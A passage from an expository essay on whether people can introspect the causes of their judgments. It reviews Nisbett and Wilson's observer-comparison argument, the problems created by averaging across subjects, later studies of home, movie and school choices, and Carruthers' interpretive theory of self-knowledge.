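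Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that people might conceivably do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them to attend to their thinking. The studies tested only the answers people gave seconds or minutes later, when a researcher asked about a particular influence.

### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions in a single experiment. They asked women to read a long file about a woman who had applied to be a counselor at a crisis center. It included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview with the center's director. The researchers varied five facts:

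- The file made clear that the applicant was physically attractive, or did not mention her appearance.
- It described superb academic credentials, or did not mention them.
- It reported that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or did not mention this.
- It reported that she had been in a serious car accident, or did not mention one.
- The reader expected to meet her, or expected to meet a different applicant.

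They varied the five facts independently, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. After reading the file, each woman judged how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients' problems, how intelligent the applicant was, and how flexible the applicant would be in dealing with those problems. She then rated, on a seven-point scale, how the facts she had read had influenced each judgment.

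A separate group of observers never saw a file. They used the same scale to answer one-line questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

The researchers expected subjects to be much more accurate about intelligence than about the other judgments, because people in the same culture largely agree on what counts as a sign of intelligence. They deliberately chose the other combinations of facts and judgments because earlier research had found that some of these facts have effects few people would guess. For instance, people tend to rate someone more favorably on several traits if they expect to meet that person.

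The researchers measured the actual effect of a fact by subtracting the average rating of women who had not encountered it from the average rating of women who had. For example, if the applicant scored 5.2 for liking when she spilled the coffee and 4.8 when she didn't, the effect of the spill would be +0.4. Each judgment therefore had five actual effects to compare with the subjects' five average reports and the observers' five average predictions. The researchers compared them using correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when the facts with larger values in one list also have larger values in the other. A high correlation means that people were largely right about the effects of the facts relative to one another, though they could still have misjudged the size of every effect.

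| Judgment | Subjects' reports with observers' predictions | Subjects' reports with actual effects | Observers' predictions with actual effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 | Similar to subjects |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 | Similar to subjects |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 | .98 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 | Similar to subjects |

Subjects knew which facts had affected their judgments of intelligence, but observers who had never seen the file knew this equally well. On the other three judgments, subjects' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, except for liking, where the relation was somewhat negative. Nisbett and Wilson describe the observers' accuracy on these three as highly similar to the subjects', but give no exact figures.

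The three judgments that people got wrong are the best evidence for a shared theory. Subjects and observers agreed closely about liking and sympathy, even though both groups were wrong. Women who had read the whole file would probably not have made the same mistakes as strangers unless both groups relied on the same beliefs. Their agreement about intelligence is weaker evidence, because they could have agreed there because both were right.

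But each correlation rests on only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot. The figures are also averages over many readers, not measures of what any one woman knew about herself. Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data in 1978 and concluded that the subjects did have access to their mental processes.

### Judgments that follow the theory

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's reports should become accurate when they use their causal theories to make a judgment. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, seem to have found such a case. They repeated part of the Nisbett and Bellows experiment with 96 business students, varying only the applicant's academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half the students to imagine being a human resources director and form an overall impression of the applicant,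 and the other half to memorize as many details as they could.

All the students then rated how nice, intelligent, flexible and sensitive to other people's problems the applicant was, and said how the facts they had seen had affected each rating. Three facts and four ratings gave 12 actual effects and 12 reported effects in each group. The correlation between actual and reported effects was .25 among students who formed an impression, which is weak and could easily be due to chance, and .97 among the memorizers.

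Beauvois and Cambon thought the memorizers had drawn few conclusions while reading, and so had to use their causal theories when they rated the applicant. They considered this more likely than the possibility that the memorizers had better access to their reasons because they still had the facts in mind. The two groups gave similar reports (.85), and the reports of students who had formed an impression matched the actual effects on the memorizers' judgments (.85) much better than the effects on their own.

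Memorizers thought the car accident made the applicant more sensitive to other people's problems, as most people would expect. Students who had formed an impression tended to hold the accident against her, but their reports followed the same expectation. The memorizers' reports fit their own judgments slightly better than the other group's reports did (.97 compared with .85), so they may have known something beyond the shared theory. With only 12 effects, the difference could also be due to chance.

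### Awareness as an advantage over observers

Psychologists had usually treated a correct report as a sign of awareness. By that standard, the women in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment were aware of what had influenced their judgments of intelligence. But the observers were just as accurate, and they had made no such judgments to be aware of. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the stimulus and the response.

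Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to research on experts. Psychologists had asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to factors such as a company's earnings ratio, and had asked clinicians the same about scores on a personality test. The psychologists then compared these answers with the weights that best fit the experts' actual judgments. Almost all the studies found at least some match. Apart from experiments on simple learning, this was nearly the only evidence Nisbett and Wilson could find that people report such influences accurately.

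But stockbrokers and clinicians learn in training how to weigh these factors, and could probably have stated their weights before seeing a single case. Nisbett and Wilson said that such studies needed "causal theory controls", such as asking a broker for his weights before he looks at the stocks, or asking what weights he thinks the average broker uses. Researchers would then measure how much better his report about himself predicts his judgments than the control answer does. If his report correlates .60 with his actual weights, and his guess about the average broker correlates .58, there is very little left for awareness to explain. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the gain would be small or zero, but they had no data from studies with these controls.

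Even a clear gain could come from private background knowledge, like the tenant's memory of living above a bus depot. Nisbett and Wilson accept this, and give the example of a man who knows he can't stand strangers who slap him on the back. He may also know that he never noticed something an observer assumes influenced him, or that he had a goal the observer doesn't know about. But private knowledge can also mislead him if he focused on something vivid but irrelevant that an observer would have ignored.

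A person can also have an advantage because the observer belongs to a different subculture. An 18-year-old might correctly say that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old who imagines being there says it would make the party worse. But if the 40-year-old is asked how the music would affect the teenager, he will probably give the teenager's answer. An experimenter who compares people's answers with observers' answers therefore has to be careful about whether the observers are predicting their own reactions or someone else's.

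Nisbett and Wilson thought people mistake this private knowledge for access to the process. When they asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he knew exactly how. He had thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. He may have had that thought, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name.

People also rarely discover that their explanations are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well during an especially stressful week, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him.

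## What equal accuracy of outsiders does and does not show

Bem asked outsiders how much Bob Downing liked turning pegs, and Nisbett and Wilson asked them what would sway a reader's opinion of a job applicant. Both times, the outsiders' answers resembled those of the people who had been in the experiment. The argument from this resemblance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders have no access to the process that produced a subject's response.
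2. Subjects identify the causes of their responses no more accurately than outsiders do.
3. When two groups are equally accurate and make similar errors, the best explanation is that both get their answers from the same source.
4. Therefore, subjects do not get their answers from inner access to the process.

Bem claimed slightly less than this. He said there is no need to assume privileged knowledge, which leaves open whether people have it and whether they would use it on another occasion.

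Even the full conclusion covers only the answers subjects gave, not everything they could have known. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) describes a similar objection that Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon raised in 1980. It concerned a study in which researchers asked some people why they supposed they had taken more electric shock than average. A person can answer by thinking of a plausible reason, which may be easier than trying to remember what went through their mind. Their answer will then resemble an outsider's, even if they could have remembered.

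### Outsiders have reactions too

An outsider has no access to the subject's process but may have access to a similar one of his own. If someone asks how much he would like an applicant who spilled coffee over a desk, he can picture the scene and notice how he feels about her. His reaction will be a good guide to the subject's if the two react alike. They could then agree because each consulted their own reaction, without using a causal theory. MacCoun suggested that this might have happened in his experiment, in which observers did as well as subjects.

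This possibility explains shared successes better than shared errors. Nisbett and Bellows's observers were badly wrong about what would make readers like the applicant, so if they consulted their imagined reactions, those reactions differed from the real ones. That could easily happen, because imagining a clumsy applicant from a one-line question is different from reading a long file about her. But the women who had read the file had real reactions to consult, and they made nearly the same errors. A shared theory explains the errors of both groups.

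### One answer by two routes

Suppose a woman remembers reading about an applicant's grades and thinking, "She must be bright." An observer who has never seen the file applies the rule that people with good grades are intelligent. Both correctly say that the grades raised the woman's rating of the applicant's intelligence. We can't infer from their agreement how either of them knew, because two accurate methods will always agree.

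Shared errors avoid this problem, but a shared causal theory is not the only possible explanation for them. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects work out what an experimenter expects. Researchers can look for such cues by describing an experiment to people who haven't taken part and asking how they would respond. If they answer as the real subjects did, the real subjects may just have given the answers that the procedure suggested.

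Nisbett and Wilson took the match between subjects' and observers' answers as evidence that subjects lack introspective access. But a reader who felt nothing special about the passage on the baby's messy crib may politely agree that it mattered because the question seems to suggest it, and an outsider may agree for the same reason. Adair and Spinner concluded that the match is a confounded test of access.

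The objection is weaker where the question suggested the real cause and subjects still denied it. In the stocking study, position affected shoppers' choices, but they denied this when asked. Still, embarrassment could explain some denials, since few people would want to admit choosing stockings by their place on a table.

### Ann, Ben and their average

The claim that subjects are no more accurate than outsiders depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which can hide what individuals know about themselves.

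Suppose Ann and Ben each judge many applicants, and three facts about each applicant could influence them. Ann cares only about grades, and Ben cares only about references. Both describe perfectly how much weight they give each fact. An outsider who knows neither of them guesses the same weights for both.

| | Grades | References | Manners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's true weights, and her report | 4 | 0 | 0 |
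| Ben's true weights, and his report | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of Ann and Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outsider's guess for each | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The outsider's guess matches the group average exactly, so it correlates perfectly with the average effects. The average of Ann's and Ben's reports does too. A researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that Ann and Ben know no more about themselves than the outsider does.

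To compare the outsider with Ann alone, we subtract each person's average from their three numbers. Ann's average weight is 4/3, which leaves 8/3, −4/3 and −4/3. The outsider's average is 1, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. The products of these paired differences sum to 8/3 + 0 + 4/3 = 4. The correlation is this sum divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, or 4 / √(32/3 × 2) ≈ .87. For Ben, the differences are −2/3, 4/3 and −2/3, and the products sum to −2/3 + 0 + 2/3 = 0. The outsider scores .87 for Ann and 0 for Ben, while Ann and Ben each score 1 for themselves.

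The averages could also be the same if neither Ann nor Ben knew their own weights. If Ann claimed Ben's weights and Ben claimed Ann's, their average report would still be 2, 1 and 0 and match the average effects perfectly, but each would score −.50 for their own weights. Group averages can show whether people know what influences people like them, but not whether anyone knows what influences them in particular.

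Averaging matters less when people react alike. If almost everyone rates an applicant as more intelligent after reading about excellent grades, the average describes each of them fairly well. But people may react differently to spilled coffee, with some finding it endearing and others careless.

Nisbett and Bellows varied the facts between subjects, so no other analysis of their data could have avoided the problem. Each woman read one file and gave one rating of how much she liked the applicant. If she read about the coffee and gave a 5, no one can know what she would have given had the file not mentioned it. The researchers could measure an effect only by comparing different women, so they could not compare each woman's report with the weight she actually gave a fact. MacCoun notes that several critics thought it unreasonable to expect a woman who had seen only one version of the file to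 detect an effect that the researchers could find only by comparing versions.

### What Smith and Miller computed

Smith and Miller obtained the data and looked for individual knowledge as far as the design allowed. According to MacCoun, they compared each woman's ratings with her own reports and found small but significant correlations. Women who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings.

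Suppose four women read about the coffee. Two say it made them like the applicant more, and they rate her 6 and 5. The other two say it made no difference, and they rate her 5 and 4. The first pair averages 5.5 and the second 4.5, so the reports carry some information about who reacted favorably. Comparing all four women with those who never read about the coffee would lose this information.

Smith and Miller called their result clear evidence that subjects have access to their mental processes. It suggests that the women's reports contained something the observers' predictions lacked. But a woman who liked the applicant could have inferred from her own high rating that whatever she had read must have helped. Bem would have predicted this inference, and an observer who had never seen her rating couldn't have made it. Some women may also just have circled high numbers on every scale.

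Other researchers have sorted people by what they said had influenced them, with conflicting results. Beauvois and Cambon describe a French study in which teachers evaluated a pupil after seeing a questionnaire about how much the pupil attributed events to their own efforts and abilities. The teachers who claimed to have ignored the questionnaire favored pupils who credited themselves most strongly, while those who said they had relied on it showed no such preference. But in a similar study of business executives judging a job applicant, only the executives who said they had considered the questionnaire showed the bias.

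Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had made their theory impossible to refute by counting correct reports as good guesses and incorrect ones as proof that people lack access. This seems unfair to the observer comparison, because it would be evidence against the theory if people regularly described themselves better than well-informed observers do. But a defender could still attribute any advantage to private background knowledge, and Nisbett and Wilson never said how much background an observer needs to rule out that explanation.

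Smith and Miller's objection that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental "processes" people supposedly can't report is harder to answer. Without a definition, one can always call an accurate report a report of mental content and say that the underlying process remains unreported. In 1980, Nisbett and Lee Ross instead asked the more definite question of whether a person is aware that a particular response depends on a particular stimulus. Most later studies addressed this question.

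### Many judgments from each person

To measure Ann's weights separately from Ben's, a researcher has to collect many judgments from each of them and vary the facts from one judgment to the next. Nisbett and Ross objected that this lets people work out their weights by observing their own behavior. Someone who rates 32 applicants can notice that she keeps giving high marks to the attractive ones, and then report that. They added that "life itself has a between design", because we meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never two who are identical except for their warmth.

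Their objection identifies a real tradeoff. Researchers can't measure what a person knows from a single judgment, but asking for many gives the person evidence for self-interpretation. Researchers can deal with this by showing the same judgments to an observer, who can notice the same pattern.

MacCoun describes several studies from the early 1980s that collected repeated judgments. In one, Peter White asked people how much they would like 32 fictitious individuals and how each piece of information had affected their judgments. Some reported immediately after every judgment, and others a week later, when they had presumably forgotten how they made the judgments and had only general theories to go on. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the traits. When White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared, just as it would for Ann and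 Ben. But the immediate group still remembered their ratings clearly, which may have helped them infer their reasons from their behavior.

Peter Wright and Peter Rip had 140 high school juniors and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person then reported what had mattered to them and estimated what had mattered to the other two family members. People were more accurate about themselves than their relatives were, even though the relatives had known them for years and had just done the same task. In a second experiment, the researchers led some people to rely on factors that others usually ignored. Their reports were less accurate than those of people who relied on the usual factors, so ordinary ideas about what matters in a college seem to have shaped the reports as well.

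Two studies of mood suggested the opposite. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, the women's opinions about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the weights the researchers calculated from the daily records, and observers' opinions were almost identical to the women's. Wilson and two colleagues later found similar results. These researchers looked at each woman separately, so the averaging problem can't explain their results. Poor memory might explain them, since the women had to sum up two months of moods at once. People may also pay little attention to why they are cheerful on a given day, in which case they would have little to remember.

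Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis told their subjects in advance that they would have to explain their judgments. Subjects' reports correlated .42 with the actual influences. When the researchers removed the part that naive observers' expectations could account for, a small but reliable .15 remained. This control is close to the one that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for in research on stockbrokers.

In MacCoun's own experiment, 146 students either rated how much they liked 32 people or observed another student's ratings. The people varied in gender, intelligence, attractiveness, sociability and politics. For each student who made ratings, MacCoun measured each trait's influence by correlating it with the student's 32 ratings. He then correlated these five results with the five reported influences. Some students reported the influences immediately and others about a week later. Observers read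 the same 32 descriptions, heard a tape of one student working through them and saw every rating.

The average correlation was .35, better than chance, and MacCoun found no reliable difference between the groups. But each combination of instructions and role contained only about 16 people, and each person's score depended on just five traits, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The result therefore does not show that the groups were equally accurate, which the argument from equal accuracy requires.

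Some observers in that experiment also heard the student think aloud, which gave them part of whatever access the student had. In other studies, observers may have had too little information. In a thesis on learning, O'Hara could not draw a conclusion from her comparison because it was unclear whether the observers had watched the learners properly.

People outperform observers more clearly when the question is about what they have in memory. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) asked 106 people general knowledge questions. When people couldn't recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognize it on a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were more accurate than those of observers who had watched them try to remember. This suggests that they had some privileged information about what they knew, though not about why they judged or chose as they did.

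Morris and colleagues describe the results of direct tests of how well people know how they make choices as mixed. This literature includes Timothy Wilson and Julie Stone's 1985 review, a 1987 article by Igor Gavanski and Curt Hoffman, and White's 1988 look back at ten years of the debate. Gavanski and Hoffman had already scored people individually and compared them with observers. But Morris and colleagues think that much of the research from this period, including Gavanski and Hoffman's, mismeasured awareness because it assumed that everyone weighs all the information and adds it up.

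That assumption can make an honest person look ignorant. Suppose Ann picks whichever applicant has the better grades, but the researcher's formula assumes that she weighs the size of every difference. The weights it assigns her will then describe her choices poorly, and her accurate report will not match them.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues ran a much larger test that allowed for different ways of choosing. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies, matched to the United States population in age, race and gender. Each person made 100 choices between two options, described in a table by nine attributes. In two studies, the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other study, the options were real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The instructions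 told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report it. Participants couldn't answer until seven seconds had passed, which discouraged clicking through.

The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices. They assumed that the larger the difference in value between two options, the more likely a person is to pick the better one. For options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))), where β measures how consistently the person follows the values. The tenant from the first section valued her quiet flat at 0.69 and the one on the main road at 0.32. If β is 5, she would choose the quiet flat about 86 percent of the time. She valued the closer pair at 0.46 and 0.39, so she would choose the better flat only about 59 percent of the time.

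For each of six possible methods of choosing, a computer program searched for the weights that best explained each person's 100 choices. The methods included weighing every attribute, deciding on a single attribute, and giving equal weight to every attribute one cares about. The program favored simpler methods unless the choices supported a more complicated one. The researchers tested it on simulated people whose weights and methods they knew, and it recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only about 40 percent of the real participants seemed to weigh and add up every attribute, though earlier researchers had assumed everyone does.

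Participants reported their own weights by saying how much they had cared about each attribute, which they had considered, and which had mattered most. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted weights.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
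| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Average without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who named the correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute. They could score nearly 1 by naming it, so the table also gives the averages without them. People might also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. But even for the three attributes that each person rated highest, the averages were .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for movies.

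Participants knew the method less well. Fewer than half named the correct one, though guessing would have been right only about 17 percent of the time. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it. Questionnaires about how introspective people considered themselves didn't predict it either, so feeling that one knows why one chooses seems to be a poor guide to whether one does.

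Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of .44, far below .80 and .86. Only three predicted .80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at .32. But the experts also predicted, on average, that 36 percent of people would name the correct method, which was almost exactly right. They underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but were accurate about how well people know their method of combining those factors.

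### Observers who saw every choice

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that self-reports would be highly accurate whenever the true causes are plausible, so high accuracy alone is not evidence against their theory. Rent, size and traffic, for example, are all plausible reasons for choosing a home. Their theory does not predict that self-reports would be much more accurate than the judgments of observers with good information.

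Morris and colleagues recruited another 600 people as observers, half for homes and half for movies, and paired each with an earlier participant. An observer saw the same two options, learned after seven seconds which one the participant had picked, and had to click on it. After 100 rounds, the observer answered the same questions about the participant's weights and method. Observers earned more for greater accuracy but the original participants did not, so any difference in motivation should have favored the observers. The researchers excluded anyone who clicked on the wrong option more than 5 percent of the time.

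The people who had made the choices still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was .17 higher for homes and .25 higher for movies, so the observers averaged about .63 and .32. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for movies. They were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to name the correct method, but the statistical evidence for this difference was much weaker than for the weights.

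These results contradict the claim that people are no more accurate than outsiders, at least for choices of this kind. The observers had the description of the options and saw every choice, so the participants' advantage can't come from watching their own choices or from a theory that everyone shares. But the observers still averaged .63 without any inner access, so much of the participants' accuracy about homes could have come from ordinary inference.

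The setting probably helped the participants, because a table listed all the relevant features in words and the researchers later asked about the same list. They did not ask about influences that people tend to overlook, such as whether a home appeared on the left or the right. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have known how much they cared about the feel of a stocking and still missed the effect of its position. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences outside such a table and may be unwilling to report some influences, such as social biases.

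### Could private theories explain the advantage?

The observers did not have the participants' memories. A person who has always hated small rooms could report that she gave size a large weight without noticing anything about how she made her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that memory explains the whole advantage.

They first considered experience. People who have rented many homes should have better theories about themselves and more past choices to remember, so they should describe their choices more accurately. But experience with homes or movies did not predict accuracy in any of the studies. This counts against the rival explanation only if experience teaches people about themselves, and someone could move house ten times without learning any such thing.

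They also checked whether observers did better when they resembled the person they were judging. If people have theories about themselves that fit their age, gender or background, a similar observer should share some of them. Similarity explained only about 1 percent of the differences in observers' accuracy, and the data favored no relationship over some relationship by more than five to one. So participants probably didn't rely on what they knew about people like themselves. The result provides little evidence about theories peculiar to one person, since even an observer of the tenant's gender, age and city wouldn't know that she once lived above a bus depot.

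Finally, choosing between rows of ratings in a table is unlike looking for a home. Morris and colleagues think that memories of real choices would therefore have helped little. But a general preference, such as hating noise, could influence choices from a table as easily as choices made while visiting homes, and a person who knew about it could report it in both cases.

Observers also lacked some evidence that an outsider could in principle have had. They did not see where the participant looked, how long she hesitated, or which pairs made her change her mind. For example, she might have remembered reading only the line about rent each time. Whether that memory counts as access to the process or as knowledge of her own behavior is partly a matter of definition, but a camera recording her eyes could have given observers similar evidence.

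Morris and colleagues say that their results do not definitively rule out such alternatives, and they propose two experiments that might. Researchers could change how people choose in an unexpected way, such as with subtle visual cues, and see whether people can report the change. Neither a theory nor memories would help people do this. Researchers could also train people to pay attention to their own thinking while they choose. If this improved their reports without giving them better evidence about their behavior, introspection would be the more likely explanation. But even if people reported their own choices more accurately than observers did, they might still be interpreting themselves from evidence that only they have, as the discussion of Carruthers's theory will show.

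### Parents choosing schools

Other recent research is less flattering. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) ran four studies, reported in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, to test whether people know what matters to them in a school. Participants imagined choosing a high school for their child and made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical schools. In the first two studies, they saw seven attributes of each school, including graduation rates, test scores and ratings from parents. Afterwards, participants stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

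To calculate revealed weights, the researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued each level of an attribute. An attribute's weight is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of these differences across all attributes. Suppose a parent values going from the worst level to the best at 3 points for graduation rate, 1.5 for parents' rating and 0.5 for test scores. The total is 5, so the revealed weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent.

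Across the four studies, the average correlation between stated and revealed weights ranged from .34 to .54. It was .52 in a general sample and .54 among parents of high school-aged children, so experience with such children made no detectable difference. It was .48 when crime rates, school spending and other nonacademic attributes replaced some of the academic ones. The stated and revealed weights led to different predictions in 16 to 21 percent of the choices.

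Measurement error accounts for some of the shortfall. To estimate how much, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose strictly according to the weights that the real participants had stated. Even for these simulated people, stated and revealed weights correlated at only .77 to .79 on average. Real participants' correlations were clearly lower in each of these three studies. But the simulated people always weighed all the attributes and never chose carelessly. Real people who decided on graduation rates alone, or who sometimes clicked carelessly, could have had lower correlations even if they described themselves honestly and accurately.

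Comparing these correlations with those of Morris and colleagues is misleading, because the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to her. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others did really gave it more. The results can differ greatly, as the example of two made-up parents shows.

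| | Graduation rate | Parents' rating | Test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First parent, revealed | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| First parent, stated | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Second parent, revealed | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Second parent, stated | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Each parent knows that graduation rates matter most to them and test scores least, and each would score above .99 by the method of Morris and colleagues. But of the two, the parent who claims to care more about graduation rates actually cares less, so by Cash and Oppenheimer's method their claims are in the wrong order.

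General knowledge can also raise a parent's score on the first method but not on the second. If most people care more about graduation rates than about test scores, a parent can score well on the first method by stating what a typical parent would want. Morris and colleagues therefore could not draw conclusions about privileged knowledge without observers. On the second method, parents who all state the typical weights do not score well, because their identical answers cannot reflect how their actual weights differ. A correlation of about .5 on this stricter measure suggests that people knew something about how they differed from others.

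Cash and Oppenheimer nonetheless conclude that people have only limited knowledge of what influences their choices, and worry that parents will choose unsuitable schools as a result. Whether the cause is faulty introspection or a faulty theory hardly matters to a family that picks the wrong school in one case out of six, but it does matter for the argument from equal accuracy. The school studies provide little evidence on this question because they included no observers who saw the same choices. The participants may have noticed themselves deciding, or they may have looked back at 14 choices and worked out what kind of parent would make them.

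## Carruthers' interpretive sensory-access view

A parent who has just picked a school may remember the words "not with those graduation rates" going through her head. Remembering them gives her an advantage in explaining her choice over observers, who couldn't hear them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that she is still interpreting herself, because she has to work out what the words express, just as she would if a friend had said them. He set out this view in *How we know our own minds* (2009) and developed it as the interpretive sensory-access theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

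Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they think, though often not why they think it. Carruthers argues that people have to interpret themselves even to know what they are currently judging or deciding. He uses the word "attitude" more broadly than psychologists do, for any mental state whose content could follow the word "that". Recalling that one was born in June is an attitude in this sense, although it involves no liking or disliking.

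### What reaches the mindreading faculty

Psychologists call the ability to work out what people think, want and feel "mindreading". Carruthers proposes that people use a single mental faculty to read their own minds and those of others, and that this faculty receives only sensory input, which includes what they see and hear, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech.

Carruthers bases this view on a theory of how the brain shares information. At any moment the brain processes far more than a person notices. When someone attends to a sight, sound or image, the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning, emotion and mindreading. Researchers call this global broadcast. He thinks the brain broadcasts sensory material but never a belief or decision as such.

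The mindreading faculty needs input from sight and hearing to interpret other people. When it receives the sight of a smiling person, it can therefore also produce the judgment "I am seeing a person smiling" without any interpretation. Carruthers sees no comparable reason for the faculty to have a direct connection to a person's own beliefs and decisions.

Carruthers calls a process "interpretive" if it draws on information about a person's current circumstances, current or recent behavior, or other parts of their recent mental life. Alex Byrne quotes this definition in his review of *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An interpretive process can be fast, unconscious and usually right.

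Feelings fall between sensations and attitudes. According to Byrne, Carruthers allows in the book that people know their current feelings of wanting or liking without interpretation. The woman who imagines a newborn in her arms can be directly aware of a warm feeling, but she still has to interpret it to learn that she wants another child. This is one sign that Carruthers softened his view. In 2009 he wrote that access to attitudes "always" results from self-interpretation, while the publisher's description of the 2011 book has "almost always".

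In the book's preface, Carruthers places his theory between two others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had denied that people introspect any mental states, even perceptions, a claim he considers too strong. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner had emphasized interpretation but still allowed introspection of many kinds of thought, a position he considers too weak.

### From a sentence to a decision

Suppose the tenant is sitting at home with two leases in front of her, and the sentence "I'll take the quiet one" goes through her head. On Carruthers's account, roughly the following happens:

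1. Unconscious processes, which may include weighing quiet against space, lead her to rehearse the sentence without saying it aloud.
2. The rehearsal creates an image of how the sentence would sound. She attends to it, and the brain broadcasts it.
3. Her language and mindreading systems interpret the sentence. It could express a decision, a prediction, or an attempt to see how the choice would feel. She has just been wondering which lease to sign, so they treat it as a decision.
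4. She finds herself thinking that she has decided. She notices no inference, because the interpretation was finished before she became aware of it.

If she had spoken aloud, her friend would have gone through much the same steps.

Carruthers denies that the sentence is the decision it seems to be. He thinks a real decision settles what to do without any further reasoning, whereas this sentence will lead her to sign only if she also has other attitudes, such as a belief that she has decided and a desire to stick to her decisions. Those attitudes operate unconsciously. He concludes that there are hardly any conscious attitudes and that there is "no such thing as conscious agency".

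This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of a decision. A promise also works only because the speaker wants to keep promises, but we still say that she committed herself by speaking. The philosopher Keith Frankish has argued that people can consciously make up their minds in a similar way, by adopting a commitment that their unconscious attitudes then carry out. One could accept Carruthers's account of how the tenant knows about her decision and still agree with Frankish that it was conscious.

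The first commenter on Carruthers's short essay *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011) raises another objection by asking how anyone could know that inner speech is a good guide to belief. To check whether I usually believe what I silently say, I would apparently need some other way of finding out what I believe. The commenter suggests that by "interpretation" Carruthers may not mean inference from evidence a person could cite. Carruthers could also reply that we assume other people usually mean what they say without having inspected their beliefs, and that we can assume the same about ourselves.

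### Why interpretation would feel direct

If Carruthers is right, almost nobody notices the interpreting. He suggests this is because the mindreading faculty relies on two shortcuts. It assumes that people who think they are in a certain mental state are in it, and that people who think they are not in it are not. These shortcuts save effort when we interpret other people's remarks about themselves, but when we apply them to ourselves, they imply that we can't be wrong about our own mental states.

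They would also stop us from double-checking. When a colleague says that he would love to come to your recital, you may notice his flat tone and wonder what he really thinks, because you know that people can lie. You hardly ever doubt that your own inner speech is sincere, so you accept your first interpretation of it. Carruthers concludes that people interpret their own speech as much as anybody else's but almost never do so consciously.

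Byrne thinks the shortcuts might explain why people believe they can't be wrong about their own minds, but not why they believe they know their minds without interpretation. These beliefs are different because a judgment made without interpretation can still be wrong. For example, we can see that an object is red without knowing its history, yet we sometimes misjudge colors. Byrne also doubts that ordinary people have any opinion about whether the brain uses the same mechanisms to understand inner and outer speech. Still, if interpretation would feel direct anyway, that feeling is not evidence against the theory.

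### The argument from confabulation

Carruthers gives most weight to confabulation, in which people sincerely attribute to themselves thoughts or reasons they never had. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes confabulate by interpreting their own behavior and circumstances, and they make the same kinds of mistakes about other people.
2. They can't tell these cases from direct knowledge.
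3. Some of the cases involve ordinary, recent thoughts that people were in a position to notice.
4. If people also had direct access to their thoughts, there should be some principle that determines when they use it and when they interpret themselves. Nobody has found one that fits the data.
5. The best explanation is therefore that people always interpret themselves.

The most striking cases come from people whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient whose right hemisphere alone saw the instruction "walk". The patient stood up and started to leave. When asked why, he said, using his left hemisphere, that he was going to get a Coke, and nothing suggests he felt he was guessing.

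This supports the first two premises but not the third. The left hemisphere had no connection to whatever made the patient stand up, so any theory would predict that it would guess. Someone who believes in direct access can say that people interpret themselves when that access fails, so Carruthers needs cases in which people interpret themselves even though nothing has failed.

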